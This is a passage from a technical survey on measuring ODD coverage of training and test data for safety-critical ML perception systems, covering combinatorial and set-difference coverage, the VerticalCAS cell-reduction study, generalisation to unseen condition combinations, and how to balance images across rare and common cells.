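| Set | Light | Weather | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | day | dry | rear |
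| Training | day | rain | rear |
| Training | night | dry | rear |
| Training | day | dry | side |
| Test | night | rain | rear |
| Test | day | rain | side |

The training images contain three pairs of each kind. For light and weather, these are day–dry, day–rain and night–dry. Pairwise coverage is therefore 9/16, or 56%. The same four images include every individual value except dusk, which is six of seven (86%), and fill four of the 12 cells (33%). Anyone who reports a coverage figure should say whether it is for individual values, pairs or cells.

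Set-difference coverage compares two datasets with each other instead of with the whole ODD:

SDCC_t(T, S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|,

where T_t \ S_t is the set of combinations that appear in T but not in S. If T is the test data and S the training data, a score of 0 means that the training data include every combination in the test, and a score of 1 means that they include none. T can also be data from real use. Unlike the other scores here, a low value is good.

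The two test images contain six pairs: night–rain, night–rear, rain–rear, day–rain, day–side and rain–side. The training set lacks night–rain and rain–side, so the score is 2/6, or 33%. For triples, the score is 100%, because neither test image matches a training image on all three variables.

Swapping the datasets changes the result. Five of the nine training pairs don't appear in the test images and so go untested, which makes SDCC₂(training, test) 5/9, or 56%.

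Set-difference coverage can be computed without a list of valid combinations, which helps when the ODD is vague. But it can't detect a gap that both datasets share. For example, neither set above contains an image at dusk, and the scores would be the same if dusk were not in the ODD.

Under all these formulas, a single image is enough to cover a combination. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) lets the developer require more. Each value has a weight, and multiplying the weights gives the number of images a combination needs. If dusk has a weight of 3 and rain a weight of 2, the pair dusk–rain needs six images. The score is the number of images that count towards these requirements, divided by the total number required. If each of the 16 pairs above needed two images, the total would be 32. Three pairs have two training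 images and six have one, so the score would be 12/32, or 38%, compared with 56% when each pair needed only one.

The name comes from projecting the data onto a few variables at a time and ignoring the rest. With 20 variables of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion cells but only 1,710 pairs of values and 1,140 × 27 = 30,780 triples (the paper prints 10,260, apparently by mistake).

Projection also helps when rules exclude some combinations. To calculate full coverage, a program has to count the permitted cells. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For pairwise coverage, the program only has to check whether each of the 1,710 pairs can occur.

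### The VerticalCAS study

Another approach is to keep whole cells but reduce the number that the dataset must fill. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, set out a procedure for this, developed at the German Aerospace Center (DLR):

1. **Grouping.** The developer merges variables that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and checks that this hides no difference that matters for safety.
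2. **Dependency analysis.** The developer works out how the remaining variables are related, and whether each relationship follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
3. **Constraints.** The developer removes combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety.
4. **Intervals.** The developer divides each variable into intervals, which should be narrower where small changes matter more for safety.
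5. **Coverage test.** A program counts the cells that contain at least one data point and lists the empty ones. The developer turns these into new scenarios and repeats the test until coverage reaches 100%.

Relationships estimated from data don't remove any cells by themselves. Even if fog is rare in the afternoon, afternoon fog is still a required cell under a strict reading of completeness. The developer can drop it only if the certification authority accepts that the probability is negligible.

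Stefani and colleagues tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft (the "intruder"). Its inputs are five variables rather than images, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it on a perception dataset. With so few variables, they didn't need to group them, and they divided each variable's range into intervals of equal width.

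| Variable | Range | Intervals in the full space | Intervals in the coverage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 options | 9 | 1 |
| **Total cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

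Collapsing two variables to a single interval each gave the largest reduction, dividing the number of cells by 288. The team collapsed the intruder's vertical speed because the intruder flies level in all of the team's scenarios, and the previous advice because it doesn't describe where the aircraft are. As a result, a dataset could fill all 192,000 cells without containing any climbing intruders, although the ODD includes them.

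The team then applied two constraints. One removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come within 100 ft of each other in the time left. With τ seconds to closest approach, the largest altitude difference that still matters is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 × τ/60) feet.

At 10 seconds this is 633 ft, so an intruder 1,000 ft above is no longer a threat. From about 26 seconds upwards, the constraint excludes none of the altitude range. Overall, it removes about 20% of the cells.

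The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which halves the remaining cells and leaves 76,416. This constraint seems to discard some safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction discards none. Suppose an aircraft is 50 ft below the intruder and descending at 300 ft/min, with 5 seconds to closest approach. It will descend another 25 ft, so the two will pass 75 ft apart, inside the 100 ft limit. The constraint also removes safe encounters, which a tester might want to use to check for false alarms.

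The data came from the team's earlier simulations and had 1.97 million rows:

| | Before constraints | After constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Required cells | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Filled cells | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |
| Cells still to fill | 185,545 | 74,415 |

Almost 97% of the cells were empty, while the filled cells contained about 305 rows each on average. Simulated flights, like videos, probably contain many near-duplicates, and nobody designed these flights to cover the ODD. The number of rows is therefore a very poor measure of coverage.

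The constraints lowered the coverage score because they removed 69% of the filled cells but only 60% of all cells. Even so, they cut the number of cells still to fill by 60%. A developer who looked only at the coverage score would think the constraints had made things worse.

The same steps would work for an image dataset whose variables have numeric or ordered values. In LARD 2.0, for example, the limits on roll at each distance would be constraints. The method does not apply to variables with unordered values, such as vehicle type, which need separate treatment. Stefani and colleagues stress that a filled cell shows only that somebody tested the condition, not that the model behaved correctly there.

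### Measures based on distance

Geometric measures treat each image as a point in a space with one dimension per variable, so they don't use intervals. Stefani and colleagues summarise a comparison of three such measures in *Coverage-driven synthetic data generation for machine learning assurance* (Hirschle and colleagues, 2024).

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Coverage is the share of the space that lies inside the hull. The hull gives a clear boundary, but empty regions inside it count as covered, and it becomes hard to compute with many variables.

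Another measure of coverage is the total volume filled by balls of fixed radius around each point, counting overlaps once. The result depends strongly on the radius, and can exceed 100% of the required space because balls near the edge extend outside it.

Kernel density estimation replaces each ball with a smooth bump that is highest at the data point and fades with distance. The sum of the bumps estimates how densely the data fill each part of the space, and the developer looks for places where the estimate is low. Hirschle and colleagues proposed this as the more scalable option. The developer still has to choose the width of the bumps, which has much the same effect as the radius of the balls.

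These measures can disagree completely. Suppose a dataset has only two variables, distance and sun elevation, each rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and contains just four images, one at each corner of the resulting square:

| Measure | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 100% |
| 5 × 5 grid of cells | 16% |
| Balls of radius 1, counting only the part inside the square | 3% |
| Balls of radius 5, counting only the part inside the square | 79% |
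| Balls of radius 5, counting everything | 314% |

Geometric measures also need a common scale. To draw a ball, the developer has to decide how many metres of distance equal one degree of sun elevation, and there is no natural distance between "rain" and "snow". Dividing the space into cells avoids both problems, and "no images at dusk in rain" is easier to act on than a low density at some point in the space. Distance-based measures are more useful as a second check, for example to find a large gap inside a wide interval.

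### Completeness, representativeness and uniformity

None of these scores measures representativeness. One simple way to measure it is to take the smaller of two shares for each condition, its share of the dataset and its share of real use, and add up the results. Suppose 90% of real driving takes place by day and 10% at night. Three datasets of 100 images would score as follows:

| Dataset | Coverage | Overlap with real use |
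|---|---|---|
| 90 day, 10 night | 100% | 100% |
| 50 day, 50 night | 100% | 60% |
| 100 day, 0 night | 50% | 90% |

By this measure, the dataset with no night images is more representative than the evenly filled one.

The vocabulary varies between documents. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project that EASA commissioned from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. It compares EASA's definition of completeness with the one in the standard ISO/IEC 25012 and finds them coherent. But the ISO definition concerns whether the data have values for all expected attributes. A collection of 10,000 daytime photographs with every field filled in could be complete in that sense and still cover only one of the vehicle detector's three light levels.

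The MLEAP team sometimes uses "completeness" and "representativeness" in surprising ways. According to the slides, the team plotted photographs of aircraft damage as points in two dimensions, before and after adding altered copies. Afterwards the points were denser but covered a smaller area. The team interpreted the higher density as increased completeness and the smaller area as decreased representativeness. Under the definitions used for cells, it would make more sense to treat the smaller area as a possible loss of coverage.

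The team found more than 80 assessment methods and selected about 20 for testing. In *MLEAP*, the project's summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude that most weren't designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and that all need rigorous expert analysis. The slides also describe a trade-off between the two properties, which the table above illustrates.

The *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management*, from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), lists "coverage of datasets" and "uniformity of datasets" as separate qualities. "Uniformity" here appears to mean representativeness, i.e. that conditions occur in the dataset as often as they do in real use. If so, a dataset with equal numbers of examples in every cell would usually not be uniform in AIST's sense.

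### Do coverage scores predict errors?

A coverage score is more useful if models make more mistakes where it is low. An early example, involving aircraft in satellite images of California, appears in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024), slides with the same title as the 2022 paper. A model trained on images from the south of the state performed worse on images from the north, but a model trained in the north showed no such drop in the south. The northern images covered 98% of the combinations in the southern ones, while the southern images covered 88% of those in the northern ones. This fits the idea that missing combinations cause errors, but the result comes from a single pair of datasets, which probably differed in other ways too.

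Cody and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90°. They calculated pairwise coverage over four variables: the digit itself, whether it normally has a closed loop, how much ink it has, and a "region" based on its general appearance. To assign the region, they used a second network to compress each image to 32 numbers, then reduced these to a position on a plane divided into 25 squares.

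| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs missing from the test images | Test pairs missing from the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of training pairs absent from the test images grew. The share of test pairs absent from the training data is the one that should matter, because it measures how much of the test was new to the model, but it barely changed after 15°. The correlation in the third column is also weak evidence, because rotation affects both numbers, and anything else that grows with rotation would have matched the fall in accuracy equally well.

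A comparison within each angle is more convincing. At 45°, 1,683 of the 10,000 test images contained at least one pair absent from training. The classifier was right on 18% of these and 49% of the others. At 15°, the figures were 81% and 96%. Rotation can't explain these gaps, since each comparison used images with the same rotation. The images with new pairs may still have been unusual in other ways that made them harder to classify.

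The result depended on the choice of variables. Without the region variable, coverage did not correlate with error, because a digit's loop and amount of ink hardly change when the digit is rotated. When the team flagged every image in a region that contained a new pair, instead of only the images with new pairs, the gap at 45° shrank to 39% against 55%, and at 75° and 90° it reversed. The method also used the correct digit as a variable, so a developer couldn't apply this version to unlabelled images from real use.

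The experiment also shows why it is better to count affected images than missing pairs. Cody and colleagues compared two training sets, one with digits rotated by 15° and one with digits at 0°, 15° and 30°. The two sets lacked similar shares of the pairs in the test data, 7.8% and 7.0%, but 1,337 of the 30,000 test images contained a pair missing from the first set, and only 232 contained one missing from the second.

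Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of Li, Ma, Xu and Cao, who argued in 2019 that coverage doesn't correlate with errors on natural inputs. Both findings could be correct, because the 2019 critique concerned coverage of the neurons inside a network, while Cody and colleagues measured variables calculated from the images and their labels.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, looked for a similar effect in six tables of data on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three kinds of classifier on ten random splits of each table, separated the test examples into correct and incorrect predictions, and measured how many combinations of values from the training data were missing from each group. They then repeated the comparison after metric learning, which transforms the variables so that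 examples of different classes lie further apart. They did this for pairs, triples and sets of four values in each table, which gave 18 comparisons. The best of three metric-learning methods increased the difference between the groups in 10 comparisons, did not change it significantly in 5, and reduced it in all 3 for the rice data.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is group size. If a classifier is 92% accurate on 762 grains of rice, it gets about 701 right and 61 wrong. Even if the errors are random, the 61 errors will usually lack more of the training combinations than the 701 correct predictions. Cody and Freeman found that the difference grew with accuracy, which this size effect would also produce. A fairer test would compare the errors with an equally small random sample of correct predictions. Metric learning also used the class labels of all the data, including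 the test examples, and a developer wouldn't have those labels for new data.

Braat and colleagues tested a coverage score on a program that plans a car's path, a different task from perception. They trained the planner on driving in Singapore and tested it in Boston. Their score multiplied the coverage of each scene by one minus its complexity, which they based on the number and type of objects and the movement of other road users. Planning errors were lower where the score was higher, but the correlations were only about −0.09 to −0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in errors. The team suggests that its scene description, which had only nine basic patterns, such as approaching an intersection, may have left out important parts of the scenes.

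For nuisance variables in images, the most relevant experiment is the one that Lanus and colleagues ran on RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. They deliberately left some values of a variable out of the training data, then compared the model's performance on images with included and excluded values. The table gives the p-value for each variable's effect on the F1 score, where a value below 0.05 is conventionally taken as evidence of an effect:

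| Variable | p-value |
|---|---|
| Biome (such as desert or forest) | 0.0002 |
| Hour of day | 0.0012 |
| Image resolution | 0.0218 |
| Season | 0.0627 |
| Satellite's angle from the vertical | 0.3729 |

A control comparison showed no sign of an effect (p = 0.71). Missing hours of the day therefore seem to matter for this model, but there is no clear evidence that missing viewing angles do. A coverage score that weights every variable equally would treat those gaps as equally serious. The slides don't report effect sizes, so a developer can't use the results to estimate how many more aircraft a model would miss if its training images left out the early morning.

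## What coverage in training does to accuracy

Other researchers have left some cells out of the training data, as Lanus and colleagues did with RarePlanes, to measure the effect on accuracy.

Suppose the vehicle detector's training images include rain by day and dry weather at dusk, but no rain at dusk and no snow. New images of rain by day show conditions the detector was trained on. Rain at dusk combines two values that appear only separately in the training images, and snow lies outside the training range. The developer needs to know how the detector performs in each of these situations, because a change to the dataset can improve accuracy in one and reduce it in another.

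### Unseen combinations of familiar values

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, ran an early controlled experiment on combinations of object category and viewpoint that were absent from training. They arranged images in a square grid, with categories as rows and viewpoints as columns. One of their datasets has 15,000 rendered images of five car models from five 18° ranges of viewing angle, making 25 combinations. They held out one combination from each row and column for testing, then trained networks on different numbers of the others.

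The total number of training images stayed the same, so a network trained on more combinations had fewer images of each. Every car model and every viewpoint appeared equally often, even in the smallest selection.

As the number of training combinations grew, accuracy on unseen combinations improved substantially, while accuracy on the trained ones fell somewhat. The team found the same pattern with photographs of toy vehicles and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes. They also checked that the improvement didn't simply come from training viewpoints being closer to the test viewpoints.

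To find out why, they measured the activity of individual neurons on a scale from 0 to 1. Selectivity compares a neuron's average activity for its preferred category (â) with its average for the others (ā):

S = (â − ā) / (â + ā).

A neuron's invariance is 1 minus the difference between its highest and lowest activity for its preferred category across all viewpoints. Suppose a neuron averages 0.8 for one car model and 0.2 for the rest, and its response to that model ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 as the viewpoint changes. Its selectivity is 0.6 and its invariance is 0.8. The combined score, √(selectivity × invariance), tended to rise with the number of combinations in the training set, as did accuracy on unseen combinations. A designer would hope for this when viewpoint is a nuisance variable, because a neuron with a high score responds mainly to the car model and its response changes little with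 viewpoint.

The network's structure also affected accuracy. Two separate networks, one for the car model and one for the viewpoint, did much better on unseen combinations than a single network with shared layers. The shared network did as well or slightly better on combinations seen in training, so a developer who tested only those would probably have chosen it.

In *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) extended the work to lighting. They rendered 45,000 car images, covering every combination of ten car models, ten orientations, three camera elevations, ten colours, five locations and three times of day. Each network trained on 3,400 of these images, so a network that saw two orientations per car model had about 170 images of each model-orientation pair, and one that saw nine had about 38.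 For lighting, they used a robot arm to photograph five household objects under five conditions (ceiling lights, or a spotlight set to one of four colours), and each network trained on 800 photographs.

| Combinations in training | Loss of accuracy on the missing combinations |
|---|---|
| Low (2 of 10 orientations, or 2 of 5 lighting conditions, per object) | 20 to 70 percentage points |
| Medium (5 of 10, or 3 of 5) | 10 to 50 points |
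| High (9 of 10, or 4 of 5) | more than 10 points |

The first two rows also include results for toy vehicles and digits. A figure caption in the same paper gives a larger loss for the first row, 40 to almost 80 points. The last row is the most useful for a designer. Even a network that had seen a car model from nine of the ten directions was clearly worse at recognising it from the tenth.

Sakai and colleagues then tried three changes to the training method: training for ten times as long, adjusting a setting that controls how the network normalises its internal signals, and adding a penalty when two images of the same object produced different activity. The largest gain was 22 points. However, the team chose the settings that were most accurate on unseen combinations in a separate trial. A developer could do the same only with some images of those combinations, and it might be simpler to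 train on those images. All three changes together did worse than ordinary training in 7 of 12 cases.

These networks had to tell one car model from another, which is harder than finding a car, so the percentages don't apply directly to a vehicle detector. The experiments also varied only one nuisance variable at a time against the object's identity, so they don't show how a detector performs after training on side views and on dusk scenes but never on a side view at dusk.

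### What has changed with current vision models

Those experiments used small networks trained from scratch, whereas developers now usually start from a model already trained on millions of images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested both approaches in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They took two properties, such as shape and colour, gave each n possible values, and included every value in k combinations during training.

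With three values per property and two combinations per value, networks trained from scratch scored nearly 100% on familiar combinations. On unseen ones, accuracy at recognising coloured digits fell by about 78%. Some properties hardly suffered, with a drop of only 3% for orientation in one dataset. Larger grids allowed the team to vary the share of combinations in training:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
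|---|---|
| Under 10% | about the same as guessing |
| 25–75% | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | above 90% on most datasets |

Uselis and colleagues also quadrupled the number of training images without adding new combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. But each value appeared in only one combination, which makes failure almost inevitable. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, colour and shape are completely confounded, and more images of red 3s can't separate them. The result doesn't show whether extra images help when each value appears in several combinations.

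The paper also proves that, in theory, a model can need very few combinations. Suppose the model represents each image as a list of numbers, and this list is always the sum of one part for the light and one for the view. Then

f(dusk, side) = f(dusk, rear) + f(day, side) − f(day, rear),

so the model can handle a side view at dusk after seeing the other three combinations. Under this assumption, and if the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough. For ten light levels and ten views, that is 20 combinations out of 100. In the experiments, however, networks trained from scratch developed this structure strongly only when they had seen more than 75% of the combinations, so a designer can't rely on the saving.

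The team tested several pretrained models, including CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled ones. They left these models unchanged and trained small classifiers on their output. All the pretrained models beat the network trained from scratch, but all improved further when the classifier saw more combinations. DINOv2 was best on shape and orientation, and CLIP was best on colour.

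More recent work also finds differences between models. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether models could identify the parts of an object from new viewpoints. DINOv3 did best overall, and SigLIP2, which learned to match pictures with text, did substantially worse. When the models had only one range of reference views, DINOv2 did better than the original DINO, although DINO had been ahead on the easier tests. In its summary of the wider evidence, *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) notes that scale alone hasn't solved the problem and that accuracy still drops on unseen combinations.

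A pretrained model can reduce the number of cells a designer has to fill, but how much depends on the model and the variable. The designer can measure this by leaving a few cells out of training and testing on them.

### Beyond the training range

Accuracy can fall much further when a value is missing from the training data altogether. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, trained car detectors on either daytime or night-time images from BDD100K. Each detector did poorly on images from the other time of day. The night-time images were harder to learn from, but learning transferred better from night to day than from day to night.

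They also compared whole datasets, using 3,000 training images from each. The scores are average precision, which combines missed cars and false alarms over all confidence thresholds, and 1 is perfect:

| Training images | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD100K | Tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| BDD100K | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Cityscapes | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

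The detector trained on KITTI was by far the best on KITTI and the worst on the other datasets. The one trained on BDD100K did about equally well on all the datasets, even though its training images all showed city streets by day. Liu and colleagues suggest that the variety of cameras in BDD100K helped. The KITTI detector transferred poorly partly because KITTI's labels leave out very small cars.

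A camera setting that nobody listed as a nuisance variable can have a similar effect. In simulated black-and-white images, detectors scored 0.79 when trained and tested at the same bit depth, whether 8-bit or 10-bit. A detector trained on 8-bit images scored only 0.62 on 10-bit images of the same scenes, even though the 10-bit images contained more detail.

A change in viewpoint can make a detector fail completely. Hallyburton and colleagues trained detectors on simulated images from vehicle-mounted cameras and tested them on images from roadside cameras. Average precision for cars fell from 0.51 to 0.00, and trucks and bicycles also fell to 0.00. A detector trained on roadside images scored 0.67 for cars. Detectors using lidar, which measures distances with a laser, showed no such fall, probably because laser points keep more of an object's three-dimensional shape. The researchers call their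 figures illustrative, and so many are exactly 0 or 1 that the tests may have included few objects. Still, the camera results fit the earlier warning about using car-height images to train software for trucks and trams.

### LARD 2.0: training at the edge of the ODD

LARD 2.0 labels some runways as "Extended ODD", just beyond the limits of the normal operational design domain (ODD). To see whether these runways help, Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector to find only runways within the normal ODD and an otherwise identical one to find both kinds. They tested both detectors on airports that were not in the training set.

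The test images contained 53,610 normal runways and 8,178 Extended ODD runways. The first detector found about 57% of the Extended ODD runways, even though its training had treated them as background. The second detector found about 95%.

Comparing overall accuracy is more complicated, because a score has to specify whether finding an Extended ODD runway is correct. The team used mean average precision, which here averages over stricter and looser requirements for how well a box must fit the runway:

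| Runways the test expects | Trained on normal runways | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 0.697 | 0.627 |
| Normal and Extended ODD | 0.650 | 0.694 |
| Normal, with credit for Extended ODD runways found | 0.688 | 0.698 |

Bougacha and colleagues conclude that including Extended ODD runways slightly reduces precision inside the normal ODD. The table is weak evidence for this. The first row counts every Extended ODD runway found as a false alarm, so it penalises the second detector for finding runways it was trained to find. The last row removes most of that penalty, and the second detector scores slightly higher there. None of the three scores shows whether the second detector became worse at finding normal runways.

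In a second experiment, the team trained eleven detectors on different mixtures of the five image sources. Five detectors used a single source, five used all but one, and one used all five. The full mixture gave the best average result, but the detectors that missed one source did almost as well, even on images from that source.

Among the single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth images did best and the one trained on the X-Plane flight simulator did worst. The X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane images but poorly on all others. The detectors trained on Bing Maps and ArcGIS, which both use flat satellite pictures, transferred well to each other's images but less well to images with more 3D detail.

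The full mixture also had several times as many images as any single source, so its advantage over the single-source detectors comes partly from quantity. A fairer test would use the same number of images in every mixture. All the test images were synthetic too, so the results show how well detectors transfer between renderers, not to a real camera.

### Light and viewpoint in synthetic training images

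*The Power of Light* (2026) reports tests of 18 detectors on real photographs. Each detector was trained on about 4,600 synthetic images of eight factory components, such as a truck cabin. The training sets combined two camera positions, three light intensities and three levels of scene detail, from an empty background to a complete virtual factory. The test set had 167 labelled photographs and 140 with no components, to check for false alarms.

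Mean average precision ranged from 35.7% to 75.8%, although every detector had the same structure and was trained on about the same number of images. In the virtual factory with bright light, images from a camera beside the lamps gave 50.0%, while images from a side-on camera gave 75.8%. The paper attributes much of the difference to glare, which washed out surface texture when the camera pointed in the same direction as the light. The side-on images also had more varied backgrounds, so light alone can't explain the whole gap.

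Average precision for one component, the cabin, fell sharply only when dim light was combined with the factory background. It was 11.3% under that combination, compared with 65.5% and 71.3% with dim light and an empty background, and 72.5% or more with brighter light and the factory background. A designer who varied light and background separately would have missed this drop.

The detector trained on bright images did best, even though the real photographs had medium light. Each detector trained on only one light level, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would have done better.

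Domain randomisation, an older approach to synthetic data, varies everything at random, often far beyond what is realistic. A car might have a checked surface and stand under purple lamps in front of a picture of a kitchen. Its users hope that a model trained on enough variety will treat the real world as "just another variation", a phrase that *Synth It Like KITTI* (Marcus, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) quotes from Tobin and colleagues. Like other random draws, domain randomisation doesn't guarantee that any particular combination appears.

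The evidence on lighting is mixed. According to *The Power of Light*, Tremblay and colleagues found that a car detector's accuracy on real images fell significantly when they fixed the lighting instead of randomising it. Another group of researchers found little benefit from randomising light colours, but in a later study some of them found it to be among the most useful variations.

Marcus and colleagues used more restrained randomisation for lidar, varying traffic, parked cars, street objects and the tilt of the sensor in the CARLA simulator. Real sensors tilt as the road rises and falls, so randomising the tilt made the data more representative and brought the positions of cars relative to the sensor close to those in KITTI. A detector trained on this synthetic data, then on a small amount of real data, almost matched one trained on the full real dataset.

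### Average risk and worst-cell risk

The experiments above are mostly about whether a cell has any images. How many images each cell should get depends on which risk the developer wants to minimise. This could be the average risk from the first section, R = Σ p(o) · R(o), which weights each cell's error by its operating frequency, or the worst-cell risk, which is the highest R(o) among the required cells.

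Moustafa and colleagues give several reasons why poorly covered conditions raise the overall risk. The most convincing is that a model generalises badly to a condition when it has few training examples of it. Their argument that small errors in rare conditions can significantly raise the total doesn't follow from the formula. If a condition makes up 0.05% of real sightings, failing on every one of them adds only 0.05 percentage points to the average error. A developer who cares about such a condition needs a different target, or has to give it extra weight because a failure there would be especially dangerous.

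A simple model shows how the two targets differ. Suppose there are only two cells, one with 99% of real traffic and one with 1%. Suppose also that the error rate in a cell with n training images is 1/√n, so that 100 images give 10% and 10,000 give 1%. The developer has 10,000 images to divide between them:

| How the developer divides the images | Common cell | Rare cell | Average error | Worst-cell error |
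|---|---|---|---|---|
| By operating frequency | 9,900 | 100 | 1.10% | 10.0% |
| For the lowest average error | 9,554 | 446 | 1.06% | 4.7% |
| At least 1,000 per cell | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1.08% | 3.2% |
| Halfway between frequency and even | 7,450 | 2,550 | 1.17% | 2.0% |
| Evenly | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.41% | 1.4% |

Covering all cells evenly gives the lowest worst-cell error but raises the average error. In this model, the average is lowest when the number of images in each cell is proportional to p^(2/3), where p is the cell's operating frequency. The rare cell then gets 4.5% of the images, instead of the 1% it would get if the dataset copied the operating frequencies. This lowers the average because the first few hundred images of the rare cell reduce its error a lot, while taking them from the common cell barely raises its error.

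Some real cells are harder than others. If a cell's error is twice as high for the same number of images, it needs four times as many images to reach the same error, so equal counts would leave it as the worst cell. Images from one cell also improve accuracy in others, since much of what a detector learns from cars by day applies to cars at dusk. A rare cell therefore needs fewer images of its own, though the experiments on unseen combinations show that it often still needs some.

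A developer can also try to improve accuracy in the worst cell without changing the dataset. During training, a program keeps a weight for each cell and raises it whenever the loss there is high, so training concentrates on the cells where the model does worst. However, if a cell has only a handful of images, a large network can memorise them. The training loss in that cell then falls to almost zero, and the program stops prioritising the cell even if the model still fails on new images from it. Synthetic data helps here because a developer can render 100 different images of the cell instead of counting one image 100 times.

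Worst-cell training can concentrate on the wrong cells. Moustafa and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty caused by noise or ambiguity in the images. If fog hides a car completely, thousands of extra images won't help, but a program that always concentrates on the worst cell will keep adding them. A cell can also look worst by chance. If a detector has a true error rate of 10% in all 120 cells and the developer checks each with 100 images, the highest measured rate will typically be about 18% or 19%.

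### The costs of even coverage

The most obvious cost is that common conditions get fewer images. Madan and colleagues observed a loss of accuracy on familiar combinations when they spread the same number of images more widely. The cost grows with the number of variables. Suppose an ordinary landing approach stays within 1° of the centreline, within 0.5° of a 3° descent, and within 5° of wings level. More than 4.5 km from the runway, LARD 2.0 draws these values evenly from ranges 6°, 3.4° and 60° wide. The share of images that show an ordinary approach is then

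(2/6) × (1/3.4) × (10/60) ≈ 1.6%.

The other 98% may help the detector with ordinary approaches too, but they do so less directly.

Covering all conditions evenly can also use up the model's capacity on conditions that hardly ever occur. A network small enough to run on a car's computer can learn only so much, and a dataset with equal numbers of images in every cell gives heavy snow in June the same weight as clear weather in June. Better constraints on which cells are required reduce this problem. Domain randomisation makes this trade-off by design, since most of its scenes are implausible.

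The least obvious drawback is that the model's confidence scores may no longer match real frequencies. Whether this happens depends on which frequencies the developer evens out. Moustafa and colleagues distinguish how often a condition occurs from how often each class of object occurs within it. Adding dusk images with the usual number of pedestrians in them has little effect on the scores, as long as the model can recognise dusk. But synthetic images usually contain the object the designer wanted to show, so adding them also changes how often that object appears in a given condition. For example, every LARD 2.0 scenario is an approach to a runway, so a detector trained on it has few or no examples without a runway.

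The correction is a form of Bayes' rule:

real odds = the model's odds × (odds in real use / odds in training).

Suppose half of the candidate boxes in the synthetic dusk images contain a pedestrian, but only one in 100 does in real dusk images. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds that a box contains a pedestrian are 1 to 1 in the synthetic set and 1 to 99 in the real one, so the score's odds must be multiplied by 1/99. This gives odds of 1 to 11, or a true probability of about 8%. If the car brakes whenever the score exceeds 0.9, it will brake for many shadows. The developer can correct the scores with this calculation, or adjust them on real images in which pedestrians appear as often as they do on the road. Real images are the safer choice because the calculation assumes that pedestrians and backgrounds look the same in both sets, which is doubtful given the domain gap.

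### Mixtures and minimum counts

Madan, Sakai, Uselis and their colleagues varied the number of combinations in training, but gave each included combination about the same number of images. Their results are good evidence for including as many combinations as possible. They provide little evidence about how evenly to divide the images, such as whether 500 images of one combination and 50 of another would give lower accuracy than 275 of each.

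A developer can therefore choose something in between. One option is to mix the two distributions:

share of images for cell o = λ · p(o) + (1 − λ) / M,

where M is the number of required cells and λ runs from 0 (even) to 1 (operating frequencies). With λ = 0.5, every common cell keeps at least half of its representative share, and every rare cell gets at least half of its even share. The other option is to give every cell a minimum number of images and divide the rest by operating frequency. For the 2,400 images and 24 cells in the first section, the results are:

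| Method | Rear view by day | Right-facing at dawn or dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Operating frequencies | 960 images | about 1 image |
| Minimum of 20, then operating frequencies | 788 | 21 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 530 | 51 |
| Even | 100 | 100 |

A minimum count per cell leaves more images for the common cells and is easy to write as a requirement. It works best with few cells, because a minimum of 1,000 images for each of 120 cells would need 120,000 images before the developer could add any extra for common conditions. To choose the minimum, the developer can train with 25, 50, 100 and 200 images from each of a few rare cells and see where the error on new images stops falling quickly. Hard cells will probably need a higher minimum than easy ones.

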